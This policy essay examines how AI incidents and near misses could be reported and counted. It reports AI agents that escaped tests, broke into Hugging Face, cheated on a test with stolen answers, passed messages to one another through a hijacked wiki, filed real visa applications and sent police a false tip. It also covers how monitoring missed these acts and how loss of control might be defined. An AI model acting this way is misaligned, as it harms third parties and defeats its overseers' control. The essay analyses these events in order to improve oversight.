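Hugging Face detected and announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then. A team at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about eight weeks earlier, in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about them. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

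### Whether OpenAI had to report it

In California, whether the breach had to be reported depends on the deception category, because it killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena find each of the category's conditions open to dispute. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deception, but they may have just used every means available without hiding it. The second condition is easier to meet, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The required increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because stealing test answers is much less serious than causing mass casualties.

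Later evidence weakens the deception argument. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, draws on a conference talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. Some of the agents' written reasoning acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI's monitoring missed this in a huge volume of text, so concealment was apparently not the main problem. A model that openly breaks the rules while nobody is reading is about as dangerous as one that hides its violations, but only the second clearly fits the state definition.

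Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which CalMatters described as a revival of parts of the vetoed bill (2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

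European lawyers disagree about whether the breach was reportable under the AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch hold that it was, while Küsters thinks it probably was not. Küsters points to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and argues that Article 55 likewise applies only to models on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

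There are at least two replies. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the prototype and copied private data from Hugging Face. If that model was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI had to report the model's actions to the AI Office, whatever the prototype's status. This seems to be the strongest argument that the breach was reportable, and the breach fits well within the Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

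The other reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may cover some models that their developers never release. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it excludes a company's own model from the rules only if the model is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that breaks into another company's servers could fail the last condition.

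Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Regulators would be left with the weaker of these arguments if an escape involved only unreleased models, and such escapes could well become more common. Arnold and Llerena expect that developers' internal models will usually be more capable than their public ones and will run with fewer safeguards during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents. In Google's case, a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

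An incident can also fall outside the rules because it causes too little harm. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but The Next Web points out that neither the five-day nor the 15-day limit clearly applies to such a case. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report after another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

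### Three sources of delay

Nearly all these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm, so the reports are lagging indicators in the strict sense. California's deception category is the main exception. At a refinery, a large enough leak counts as an incident even if it hurts no one, but an AI model can escape from its test environment without meeting most of these laws' definitions of an incident.

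Reports can be delayed further because the time limits start when the company becomes aware of an incident. Suppose two companies have identical security breaches on July 1. One notices the next day and reports by July 7, while the other notices on October 1 and reports by October 6. Both meet the Code's five-day limit. A company that never notices has nothing to report, so better monitoring would raise the number of reported incidents. A company could plausibly miss an incident, since outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the wiki.

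Outsiders then have to wait for the authorities to release information, which may never happen. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish reports. When the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki, its spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Even regulators may not have a reliable count of incidents. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

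### How high to set the threshold

There are good reasons not to make companies report everything. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations with suicidal Americans in 2025, and no agency could read a report on each. The staff who would write the reports are often also the ones trying to contain the problem. Companies worry about liability too. In the EU, a report is not an admission of fault, but a written account of what went wrong may still help people who sue. Companies that face large fines for failing to report can also reasonably expect clear rules about what to report. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is easy to apply, at least once the extent of the harm is clear.

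It also produces very little information. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would hear about a disaster of that size anyway. They add that officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows greater risk, without the facts a report is supposed to provide. They think companies should report what is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safeguards. To limit the workload, they would use short initial notices and periodic reports, and require detailed disclosures only for a narrower set of events.

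This is a better tradeoff than the one in the state laws, because a brief notice is a small burden on a company and the Hugging Face breach would clearly have required one. Its weakness is a lack of legal certainty, since "unexpected" is at least as hard to define as "deceptive", and Arnold and Llerena rely on regulators to settle the details in revisable rules. They also expect regulators to care less about some types of event once those are well understood. Dropping such events makes sense if the aim is to learn about new dangers, but the total would then fall with each revision, as refinery counts did when API changed its thresholds. To follow a trend, regulators would have to keep counting some events under a fixed definition, including those that are no longer unexpected.

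## Near misses and loss of containment in AI

Most legal reporting duties don't cover an AI agent that escapes from a test and happens to do no damage. Several researchers and companies want to collect reports of these near misses, and most use US aviation's confidential reporting system as their model. They also have to decide which events to count. Refineries count losses of containment, but that term is hard to define for software.

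### Who would report, and to whom

In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for the people who develop, design and deploy AI systems to report near misses voluntarily, confidentially and without punishment, because the public databases rely on news reports, which seldom explain how somebody prevented harm. Aviation uses the same principles, but only those with the power to punish can promise not to. In aviation, a single agency, the FAA, held that power. For AI, it is divided among the EU, several US states and the courts.

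The purpose of incident reports determines who should receive them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare. They found that few systems aim both to learn from failures and to hold companies to account, because the threat of fines discourages reports. They call NASA's aviation system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that cannot punish. Regulators may also be reluctant to encourage reports if a long list of failures would make them look bad. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that policymakers may need several systems, each with one goal. They would also collect reports from users and others outside the companies, as happens with pesticides, where doctors, poison control centres and farm workers each know part of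 what happened.

Two proposals from 2026 are more specific. Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by GovAI in September, argues for extending the mandatory reporting laws to near misses, and to failures during training, testing and internal use. The other, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), came from industry in August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others drafted it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations.

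| | US aviation | GovAI | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other individuals | Frontier AI developers, by law | Member organisations, by agreement |
| Who receives the reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The authorities named in existing laws | SAFE itself, with governments as observers |
| Protection | Limited immunity; NASA removes names | Trials of safe harbours | Confidentiality, but no formal safe harbour |
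| What others learn | Anonymised reports, open to all | Lessons shared across the industry | Recommended controls, and some factual reports |

Kara's proposal covers near misses, as aviation reporting does, but it includes no independent body to receive reports and offers immunity only as an experiment. It is closer to the work of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes and has no power to regulate. Kara wants independent investigations of serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise.

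SAFE would work faster than either. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a confidential first report within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, compared the software that records this to a flight recorder. But flight recorders are used to investigate crashes, while NASA's system depends on what people are willing to report. AI developers may rely less than aviation does on people reporting their own mistakes, provided they keep and read their agents' logs.

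The bigger difference from NASA's system is that SAFE has no public body at its centre. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA, objects to this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, so that a company could not withhold them merely to avoid embarrassment. In a comment on the essay, Justin Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes. He added that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake on their screens whether or not the pilot reports it, while outsiders cannot see an AI company's mistakes in the same way. This seems the harder problem for SAFE, because immunity is most useful to people who expect to be caught, and an AI company can often expect its mistakes to go unnoticed.

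The SAFE alliance also lacked OpenAI and Anthropic, Cybersecurity Dive noted in August. Those two companies' agents had caused most of the concern.

After Anthropic disclosed a new set of incidents in October 2026, the White House's AI task force said companies must report incidents immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with law enforcement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force as calling this "not optional". The task force's statement did not explain how the government would penalise a company that stayed silent. The demand may well speed up reports of clear harm, but it gives companies little reason to report an ambiguous event that nobody else noticed.

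### More danger or more candour

If any of these reporting systems starts operating, the number of reports will probably rise. That could mean AI agents are escaping more often, or that companies are looking harder for escapes and admitting more of them.

A company's incident count depends heavily on whether it looks for incidents. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. This raised its total from zero to three, although all three incidents had happened before the review. A regulator who ranked companies by their totals would have placed Anthropic below a company that had the same failures but had never looked for them.

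Dividing incidents by exposure is less helpful for AI than for a refinery. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs, which gives one incident for every 47,000 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a later search, which gives one incident for every 120 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because Anthropic searched far more records and counted them in a different unit, not because the models were safer.

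One option is to stop using the total number of near misses as a measure and instead track their severity (how close they came to disaster), whether their causes recur, and whether companies finish the repairs. Suppose a company reports 100 near misses in one year and 300 in the next, while those in which only luck prevented harm fall from 30 to 12. More willingness to report is then a better explanation for the higher total than more danger, because people who have become more open are unlikely to start hiding the worst cases.

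Repeated causes are informative even when the incident count is unreliable. All four incidents in The Next Web's account happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An engineer would treat that as one problem that occurred four times. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that regulators similarly assess incidents together if they share a cause and occur within a set period. They borrowed the idea from EU rules on computer failures at financial firms.

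The result depends on how investigators describe the cause. In a follow-up, Anthropic also found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Closing the internet connection fixes the configuration error but neither fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. A company that had filed the earlier cases under "configuration error" would have recorded this one as a new kind of problem.

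Completed repairs are the easiest of the three to count. Kara proposes that authorities follow up on them, and SAFE's 90-day update serves the same purpose. But companies would be rating the severity of their own incidents and choosing their own repairs, so the figures need an outside check. Anthropic has tried one version of this by giving METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

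### Three definitions of containment

Refineries count releases above a fixed size, which leaves managers less room for judgement and makes reporting depend less on their candour. Journalists already use the language of containment for AI. Defense One called the OpenAI escape a "containment breach", a phrase that could mean at least three things.

Under the narrowest definition, containment is lost when a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leave the developer's control. This is the closest equivalent to a leaking tank. Developers could detect it from unusually large outgoing transfers, suspicious entries in access logs, or a copy in somebody else's hands. Gomez and colleagues want such a theft reported before anyone is hurt, as the World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox. But this definition excludes the Hugging Face breach, because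 the agents acted over the internet and nobody has reported that any weights were taken. Read literally, it also includes the deliberate release of any open-weight model. Restricting the definition to unauthorised copying solves that, but the theft of an obsolete model would still count the same as the theft of the most capable one.

Under a second definition, containment fails when an AI system acts outside its authorised environment. The evidence would come from network logs, records of the agent's actions and complaints from the owners of other systems. SAFE's draft is close to this definition. It would have members report unauthorised access to a third party's system even if the agent believed the system was simulated, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

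The definition depends on what "environment" means. If it means the networks an agent may reach, the definition excludes the UK test, where the agent misbehaved on the internet but was allowed to use it. It also excludes the coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database, which it could already reach. If "environment" means the actions an agent may take, the definition covers both cases but also includes trivial ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. These are worth fixing but barely count as escapes. Developers also write the permissions themselves, so a developer with vague rules would record fewer breaches than one with strict rules.

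The third definition concerns control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) covers AI agents that work inside the company that developed them. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. Carlucci et al. question, for example, whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough when agents act so fast. A company could observe how long a shutdown takes, whether its backups work and how quickly an alert reaches a person. Staff can measure most of these in drills, so they are also useful as leading indicators.

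This definition is less useful for counting failures. Control can erode gradually, without a specific date on which it was lost. The definition can miss a brief escape that ends before anyone tries to intervene, since the developer might have been able to stop it. It may also include too much: nobody can recall a published open-weight model, so a literal reading would make every such release a permanent loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues exclude ordinary software faults and security failures unless these plausibly contribute to the loss, but two analysts could easily disagree about which ones do. Other researchers reserve "loss of control" for permanent cases, while some EU usage also includes temporary departures from intended behaviour.

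### Where the chemical comparison fails

These arguments are less common at refineries because escaped gas leaves less in the tank and thins out in the air. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft. The thief can also easily make more copies, and fixing the leak doesn't remove them.

Developers also release their models on purpose. A refinery ships its products in pipes and trucks that still count as containment, but an AI company sells agents to act on websites and in other people's computer systems. The failure is acting there without permission, which depends on contracts and instructions that no instrument can measure.

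The unit of measurement is the hardest part to replace. API can set its thresholds by weight because the amount of gas released is a good indication of how severe an explosion could follow. AI incidents could be measured by the number of outside systems an agent reached, the number of records it copied or the hours before somebody stopped it, but nobody has agreed on any of these measures. The number of actions is a poor guide to potential harm. OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on the German wiki with no demonstrated harm, while an Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a single false homicide tip in July 2026 that could have led detectives to an innocent person.

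Severity scales can also understate harm that spans several categories. Gomez and colleagues applied a five-level scale to ten cases. Two of them, involving sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, reached level three in several categories but did not reach level four in any, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. The scale did not combine scores across categories.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) sets lower thresholds for more toxic materials, and an AI standard could do the same for more capable models. The standard's maintainers would have to keep revising the capability classes, because a model that stands out this year may be ordinary the next. Each revision would make it harder to compare incident counts from before and after the change.

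### Four events in tiers

The scheme below is an illustration, and no standards body has adopted it. Tier 1 covers stolen weights and cases where an AI system damages somebody else's system or takes private data from it. Tier 2 covers unauthorised actions on an outside system that cause no lasting damage. Tier 3 covers events that a safeguard stopped. Tier 4 would hold measures of routine discipline, such as the share of shutdown drills that staff completed on time, so none of the four events belongs there.

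One of the events comes from Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted 20 real visa applications, all incomplete. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that one dated from May and 19 from August, that the department had processed none of them, and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

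| Event | Weights left the developer's control? | Acted outside its authorised environment? | Developer unable to constrain, reverse or halt it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies an unreleased model (invented) | Yes | No, a person did it | Yes, for the copy | 1 |
| OpenAI's agents copy private data from Hugging Face | No | Yes | Arguably, since OpenAI did not know in time | 1 |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | No | Yes, if this means permitted actions | Probably not | 2 |
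| A network filter blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, and staff end the run (invented) | No | No, it only tried | No | 3 |

The definitions agree only on the last event, in which nothing got out. The theft and the Hugging Face breach both belong in Tier 1, but a definition based on weights would count only the theft, and one based on the agent's environment would count only the breach. A standard would probably have to count any event that meets either definition, as API does with releases that meet any one of its criteria.

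The visa applications are the most awkward case to classify. The form was open to the public, so the model did not have to break through anything to reach it, and a definition based on networks might not count the event. Anthropic described the cases in its report as having had "minimal real-world impact" and as much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July. That fairly describes the outcome, but the event belongs in Tier 2 rather than with the blocked attempt in Tier 3, because the model had already left the exercise and acted on a live government system. The State Department's failure to process the forms resembles a dike that catches a refinery spill, which is still a loss of containment.

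The tiers do not define what counts as one event. Counting each application gives 20 events, counting each month in which one occurred gives two, and grouping by cause gives one. Anthropic found the incidents only in late September, so a chart published in the summer would have shown none.
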